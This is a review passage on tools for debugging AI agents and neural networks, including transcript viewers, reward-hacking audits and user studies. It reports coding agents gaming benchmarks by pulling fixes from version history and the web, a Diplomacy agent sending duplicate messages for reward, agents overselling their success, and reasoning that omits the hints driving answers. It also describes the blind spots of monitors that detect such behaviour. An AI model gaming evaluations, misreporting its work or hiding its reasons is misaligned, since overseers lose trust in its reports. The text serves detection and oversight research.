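### AGDebugger

Docent is most useful to a developer who has many runs and doesn't know what is wrong with them, while AGDebugger, from Microsoft Research, is for examining one failed run by a team of agents. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, who describe the tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), designed it after interviewing five developers, who had to restart a task from the beginning to test any change. The researchers tried it on a team of five agents: an orchestrator that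 plans and gives instructions, a coder, an executor that runs the code, and two agents that read files and browse the web.

All messages between the agents pass through a queue. Before each message, AGDebugger saves every agent's state, such as the browsing agent's web address and position on the page. When the developer edits an old message, AGDebugger restores the states from that moment, puts the edited message in the queue and lets the agents continue in a new branch. An overview draws each branch as a column of rectangles, one per message, coloured by type, sender or recipient. The columns line up at the fork to show where the branches begin to differ. For benchmark tasks, a tick or cross shows whether each branch reached the right answer. The restored state is only approximate, and AGDebugger can't take back an email an agent has sent.

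The user study had 14 participants and used two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One was how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had. The other was which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents had answered both incorrectly, in runs of 71 and 90 messages.

Six participants looked for errors, using AGDebugger for one question and a version of it without resets or the overview for the other. They read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before editing anything. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full tool.

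The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Fourteen of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table by walks and read the first row. Two of the eight succeeded, both by editing an early message.

The study therefore gives no evidence that rewinding helps people diagnose a fault, and it had no comparison group for the repairs. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. Epperson and colleagues suggest running each edit several times to check whether it works.

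### Viewers from 2026

*AgentStepper* (2026) presents a tool that lets a developer pause a coding agent before and after each tool call and compare the code at each stage. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for bugs in two agent programs. In one program, a tool reported success without changing the file, which was hard to see in the logs but easy in the code comparison. Participants with AgentStepper found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with log files in 2 of 12. The paper calls this difference statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test gives about a 7 per cent chance of a result at least this extreme if the tool made no difference. On questions about what an agent had done, the two groups' median scores were nearly equal, at 67 and 64 per cent.

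Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a clearer gain for VibeTrace in *From Watching to Steering*. The tool draws a coding agent's run as a branching tree, marks errors in red and lets the user fork the run at an earlier step. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what agents were doing, where they went wrong and why. They got 95 per cent right with the tree and 76 per cent with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and each covered only part of a run. The study didn't test whether people would find a fault in a long run without a question to direct them.

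Very long runs need a coarser view. Transect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a single timeline of recorded events, token use, helper agents and a language model's labels for each activity, with links to the transcript. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run produced 13 million tokens, 89 per cent of them in work delegated to helper agents. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, which a reviewer who read only the finished paper could easily miss.

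### Looking for reward hacking

An agent that can run commands and use the web has many ways to score well without doing its task, and developers now use transcripts to look for them. At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64 per cent, with no such jump on other benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that transcripts showed the agent searching the project's version history, which still contained the later fix. After engineers removed that history, the team reviewed more transcripts and found agents looking for solutions on GitHub, in package registries and in web archives.

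Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an agent to audit transcripts from the same benchmark. The audit classed 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes as retrieving the fix. The model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent with the version history sealed and internet access restricted. If the audit was right, the model had retrieved the fix in about 55 per cent of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but its score fell by only 14.1 points, so it could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

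CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives each transcript to three models with a list of known tricks and averages their confidence. In December 2025 it reported, after people had checked the results, that GPT-5 had used online solutions in three of its Cybench successes and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. Stein, Brown and colleagues later found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking on Cybench as previous audits had (*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*). Their program, Meerkat, clusters the transcripts and has an agent compare related ones, so it can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single transcript.

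Meerkat also revealed that the developers of the top entry on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 had cheated by giving their agent instruction files that contained answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 per cent and it dropped to 14th place.

Transcripts from training can show a fault before the reward does. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,400 transcripts from two training runs on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They passed the text through a separate model and recorded that model's sparse features, which are like those in attribution graphs. A feature for ending a phase of the game correctly separated the successful run from the failed one at the sixth training step,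 three steps before the rewards did. The team analysed the runs afterward and had only one of each kind, so they can't say how often such a signal would give a false alarm.

Other features exposed reward hacking in the successful run. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A plain text search confirmed both trends.

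The Diplomacy study also tested whether convincing findings are useful. Three experts rated the hypotheses that a language model had drawn from summaries of the transcripts, and judged them worth exploring in 90 per cent of ratings. Then 32 volunteers tried to tell which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Only one of the six summary-based hypotheses improved their accuracy, compared with 7 of 12 based on groups of features. The short excerpts put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage.

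### Errors by the viewer's own model

Meng and colleagues concede that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such errors, using 5,021 labelled responses, some honest and some containing reward hacks. Five models completed the whole test.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
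| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The first four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of agents using tools over many turns than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These two datasets differ from the rest in other ways too, so the number of turns may not be the cause. Stronger models than these are now available and may make fewer mistakes. But the test excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, and the run that Pilditch and colleagues examined was about 400 times that length.

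Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when cheating is rare, because someone has to read the flagged transcripts. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain a hack and the model wrongly flags 2.2 per cent of the others, the developer gets about 22 false alarms, more than twice the number of real cases.

Using several models as judges helps only partly. Pilditch and colleagues point out that judges can agree on an incorrect label, so establishing that a label is correct requires comparing it with something like an expert's validated judgement. Adams and colleagues add that judges built to detect known hacks will miss new ones.

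Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a format intended to make the analysis easier to check. The user can inspect each database query and prompt before a model reads the transcripts, then follow the model's citations. In a demonstration on successful runs from the coding benchmark SWE-rebench, the team found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. The citations help users spot runs that the model wrongly flagged, but to find cheating that the model missed, someone also has to read a sample of the runs it cleared.

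### What an agent's reasoning leaves out

A viewer may mislead users even when it reproduces an agent's written reasoning exactly, because that reasoning may omit what drove the action. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint acknowledges it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently use the hint without mentioning it, and often continue reasoning long after settling on an answer. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The paper also compares how important individual reasoning steps appear with how much they affect the output.

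According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A faithfulness rate measured on quiz questions may therefore not apply to a coding agent.

An agent's account of its results needs checking too. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used language-model judges on real coding sessions and found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 public transcripts. Tool calls are firmer evidence than the agent's own account. In the Poolside case, the transcript contains the command the agent used to search the version history, whatever it wrote about its reasons.

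To test a suspected reason for an agent's behaviour, the developer can remove it from the transcript, resume the run several times, and compare the results with unedited reruns. An example from Docent changes the file path in AgentHarm, making it possible to link the refusal to the path without relying on Claude's explanation.

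## How the tools differ, and whether they help people find faults

The table compares twelve of the tools from earlier sections. Retraining with new settings does not count as intervention.

| Tool | What it records | Internals or behaviour | When people use it | Covers | Intervention | How its makers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMVI | Word vectors, ranks, gradients | Both | During training | One model | No | Invented user |
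| LAMVI-2 | Settings, scores, word distances | Both | After training | Many models | No | 12 students, half without the tool |
| Embedding Projector | Vectors and labels | Internals | After training | One model | No | Examples |
| CNNVis | Activations, weights | Internals | On saved copies | One model | No | Case studies with six experts |
| LSTMVis | Memory values for each word | Internals | After training | One model | No | Case studies, web statistics |
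| DRLViz | Memory values, game events | Both | After training | One agent | On a separate page | Three experts |
| DQNViz | Actions, rewards, screens, value estimates | Both | After training | One run | No | Case studies |
| ReLVis | States, actions, rewards | Behaviour | After training | Many runs | No | Makers' own case studies |
| CoinRun interface | Activations, attributions, play | Both | After training | One agent | Weight edits by its makers | Case studies, weight edits |
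| Attribution graph viewer | Sparse features and their links | Internals | After training | One prompt | Yes | Case studies with interventions |
| Docent | Transcripts | Behaviour | After training | Many runs | Yes | Case studies with reruns |
| AGDebugger | Messages, agents' saved states | Behaviour | After a failed run | One run | Yes | 14 users, six of whom also tried a reduced version |

Of the twelve tools, only LAMVI follows training as it happens. The tools that allow intervention all work on a finished model, so a developer can use them to test what causes an output, but has to retrain the network to test which part of the data or settings caused the fault.

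Tools that cover many models or runs compare scores, distances or behaviour. Comparing single hidden units would be hard, because unit 40 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. Most tools for viewing a network's internals therefore show only one network, so the developer can't tell from the display whether a pattern would reappear after retraining.

Later tools more often let developers intervene to check what they think they have seen, as Hilton and colleagues did when they edited the CoinRun agent's weights. Only the LAMVI-2 and AGDebugger studies compared the tool with an alternative. LAMVI-2's users chose slightly better models, but the study was too small to rule out chance. AGDebugger's users described errors no better than they did with a reduced version of the tool.

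### What 52 evaluations contain

The wider field has the same weakness. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) compared what papers on visual tools for machine learning claim with the evidence they give. They started with 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022 and kept 76 that presented an interactive display, explained how it could change a model or its training, stated design goals and included an evaluation. They read 52 of these closely, including the papers on CNNVis, ActiVis, LSTMVis, DQNViz and DRLViz, and spent two to three hours on each.

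In 40 of the papers, the toolmakers consulted experts about what the tool should do. The groups ranged from 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the experts included the toolmakers themselves. Only five papers involved both machine-learning experts and experts in the field the data came from, although many of the tools require both kinds of knowledge. Several teams also had experts evaluate a tool they had helped design. People who have asked for a feature are likely to see its value, so their approval is weak evidence of how well a newcomer could use the tool.

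Convolutional networks were the most common subject, with 20 papers, followed by recurrent networks with 8. Many papers used the same few image collections: ImageNet in 9, CIFAR-10 in 7 and MNIST in 6. Researchers have studied these collections for years, so a tool can appear to succeed by showing a pattern they already knew.

| What the paper reports | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A case study or worked example | 52 |
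| Users' opinions of the tool | 34 |
| A change that somebody made to the data, model or training | 27 |
| A change made by an expert who used the tool | 15 |
| The effect of a change | 19 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |

Thirty-three papers therefore give no evidence of what any change did to the model. Fifteen describe only hypothetical changes, and ten describe no changes at all. These figures are more striking because Subramonyam and Hullman had kept only papers that explained how the tool could lead to a change.

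Many papers drew general conclusions from one to three examples, and later papers cited them as proof that visual analytics "has achieved great success". Subramonyam and Hullman object that a successful example shows only that a tool can help. To show that it usually helps, researchers would need many cases and a baseline of what the same experts would do without it.

The counts depend on judgement. The two researchers agreed on categories using five papers, then divided up the rest, so usually only one decided whether a paper had reported an effect. They do not explain how they chose 52 of the 76 papers. The review also stops in 2022, before most tools for language models appeared.

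### The case for case studies

Toolmakers have a reasonable defence of this way of working. Few people can debug a deep network, and fewer still can spare a day to learn a prototype, so a trial with 60 experts is often impossible. A controlled trial also needs a task with a known answer, so it can't measure whether a tool helps people notice things that nobody thought to ask about, which is part of the reason they explore a network. Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this, saying that case studies suit exploratory design work and that it may be too early to expect results that other teams can replicate.

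A tool can also be useful without proving anything, if it suggests hypotheses that people can test in other ways. Rauber and colleagues, for example, saw the double clusters of house numbers and tested their hypothesis by retraining.

A tool that suggests hypotheses about faults is less useful the more often those hypotheses are wrong. Suppose each check takes a day of retraining. If one suggestion in three is right, a developer spends about three days on each real fault, but if only one in thirty is right, it takes about a month, and reading the code might be quicker. Case studies rarely include enough information to work out how often a tool's suggestions are right. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally do not describe how the team chose its examples, and they ask toolmakers to report the time and effort behind each example, along with the model's performance before and after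 any change.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can plant faults themselves so that they know what there is to find. A trial of Umlaut did this with 15 people, nearly all graduate students. Umlaut checks a training program for common mistakes and lists them in a browser beside the loss curves, with an explanation and often a suggested fix. The researchers put three bugs into each of two short programs that classified CIFAR-10 images. One bug set the learning rate to −1,000 instead of 0.001. Each person spent up to 15 minutes on each program, one with Umlaut and the other without it.

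| Average per program, out of 3 bugs | With Umlaut | Without Umlaut |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Fixed | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The difference is statistically significant, and it does not come from one group being more skilled, because every participant worked under both conditions. But Umlaut has specific checks for several of the planted bugs, including learning rates outside the usual range. Participants also got written diagnoses along with the charts, and the diagnoses alone might have produced the whole gain.

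Developers of rival programs have tested Umlaut's automatic checks on a broader range of faults. *DeepFD* (2022) reports that Umlaut raised an error for 50 of 52 buggy programs but diagnosed only 14 correctly. Many of its false alarms occurred because it treats every network as a classifier. In *DeepDiagnosis* (2021), Umlaut identified 26 of 53 buggy models and located the fault in 3. The rival developers had an interest in Umlaut doing badly, and neither paper tested people using it. Even so, the results suggest that the students would have found fewer bugs if the team had chosen the bugs without regard to Umlaut's checks.

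*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tests whether people can detect faults using saliency maps. Fifty-four people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and the maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale.

| Network | Median rating with each of the three kinds of map |
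|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4, 4, 3 |
| Relied on a misleading cue in the training images | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting a network with a randomised top layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. The maps mattered most for the network that relied on a misleading cue. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it.

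The maps could reveal this kind of fault. When the team separately trained a network on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo, the maps marked the background. The maps could not have helped much with wrong labels, because an image's map looked much the same whether the network had trained with the right label or the wrong one.

All the participants saw maps, so the study can't establish whether the maps helped or hindered them. They also judged dog breeds, which many people can recognise. Someone without medical training would find wrong predictions about medical scans harder to spot and might rely more on the maps.

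### Over-trust in displays

People may also trust a model too much because it comes with charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied this among data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model used age, education, occupation and other facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

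Eleven data scientists each explored the data and model with one of two popular tools. The first tool fits a model that adds up one curve per input, then draws those curves. The second, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs. Each participant had a printed tutorial and answered questions that pointed towards the problems. Participants got credit for finding a problem if they expressed confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests.

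| Problem | Number who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were too old for present-day use | 10 |
| A few misclassified people were too little to go on for improving the model | 8 |
| Some missing ages had the average, 38, in their place | 4 |
| Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

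The average participant noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and most missed the ones planted in the data. Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at exactly 38. One participant accepted the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Half the charts were genuine, and in the other half the team had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people voiced suspicions or in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all respondents rated it as ready. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately explain the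 score plotted on the charts of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the other charts. About half misunderstood the scores completely.

More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This is encouraging for tools aimed at specialists, although it is only a correlation.

The study had no group without charts, so it can't show that the charts caused the misplaced trust. Its models were also built from decision trees, not neural networks. But t-SNE maps and attribution graphs are harder to read than a curve of income against age, so there is little reason to expect people to misread them less. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies of practitioners and lay people as evidence that users misuse and over-trust such tools.

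The tutorials in this study were not enough, though better instructions may help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports better results with ten practitioners. Most used its tool to answer questions correctly, despite trouble with background ideas such as the prior probability of a class. The paper argues that every tool should include a well-designed tutorial.

### After-action review

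A stricter routine for using a display may help people find faults more than a tutorial does. The US Army devised after-action review to debrief people after training exercises. Participants compare what should have happened with what did happen and ask why they differed. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this method on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI.

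The participants watched an agent lose a battle game built with the StarCraft 2 engine. At two points in the game, they examined a tree of the moves the agent had considered, with the future states it predicted and its estimated chance of winning. The tree contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted that two soldiers of a certain type would appear, although the only building that made them could produce only one per round. In another, it gave one move a 99 per cent chance of winning and a nearly identical move a 0.1 per cent chance. The bugs had all occurred naturally, but the team exaggerated some because people in pilot tests had rarely found them.

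Everyone saw the same tree. The review group also had to explain why the agent had acted as it did, say what they would change, finish each row of the tree before starting another, and answer questions about each problem they found. They could also label the problems.

| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
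| Bugs found as a share of problems reported | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group found about three times as many bugs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The paper's figure of "almost six times as likely" is an average odds ratio, which overstates how much more likely the group was to find a bug. The group reported more problems, and its reports were no less accurate. Even so, a developer would have had to check between five and six of them for each real bug.

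The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the questions, the fixed order or the labels. People whose labels referred to game concepts, arithmetic or the agent's reasoning scored higher, but this may be because people who understood the game better wrote better labels.

Both groups had the display, so the study tested the routine, not the display. The results still show unusually clearly how much people miss on a screen. Every bug was visible in the tree, but people who explored it freely missed 92 per cent of the bugs, and those who followed the routine missed 77 per cent. Other toolmakers typically let users explore freely. Developers who already understand neural networks might do better, but nobody has shown this with a comparable test of the tools in the table.

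Khanna and colleagues chose two decisions they knew contained bugs, whereas a real user would have to pick from as many as 40 in each game. To help users choose, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, added timelines of the whole game and review questions about which moments deserve a closer look. In their example, an invented user notices that the agent has spent money in the wrong part of the battlefield, and later that buying one extra soldier raises its estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 98.7 per cent. The paper has no user study, so it does not show whether the timelines help people find the right moments.

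### Recent studies

Several studies of displays for language models from 2025 and 2026 did not measure whether people found faults. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two tools by what people learned about how a model generates text. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring sparse features and had 12 students assess the tool's parts and general usability.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested comprehension with 18 undergraduates, who rated the attribution heatmap lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. The paper found no significant link between experience with language models and correct answers, and interpreted this as a sign that the tool had helped beginners catch up. But a study this small could easily miss a moderate link, and the measured correlation was positive, at 0.30.

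Some users ignore the displays. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) presents a program that searches computer logs for unusual entries and explains them in a chat window and through attention and attribution displays. Ten of 13 users found the chat easy to use. Seven either did not use the displays or did not find them useful, while four rated them very useful.

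Studies of transcript viewers have come closer to testing whether the tools help people find faults. AgentStepper's users looked for real bugs, and VibeTrace's users answered questions about where a run went wrong. Both studies compared the tool with an ordinary log. Researchers can recruit participants for such tests more easily because many programmers can read transcripts.

### Use in practice

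There is little published evidence on how often developers use these tools in their work. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of data scientists and other professionals in industry, described the effect of interpretability on practitioners as poorly understood. Most toolmakers do not track their tools after publication, though a few of the 52 papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's review give usage figures such as page views.

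The known cases of regular use, such as TensorBoard, ActiVis and the transcript audits at Poolside and Cursor, mostly involve tools that fit into software that developers already have. All four people who tried *iNNspector* (2024), a debugging tool, agreed that it made data from their experiments much easier to reach. One said that its value would depend on how long it took to prepare a model, and that he would most likely use it if it ran easily with his own. *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) studies how developers handle failures in image models before release, and calls for better interfaces and specialised training.

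A tool's popularity can also lead people to trust it too much. Some data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted SHAP partly because it was public and popular. One said they did not fully understand its scores but assumed the tool must be showing them for a reason.
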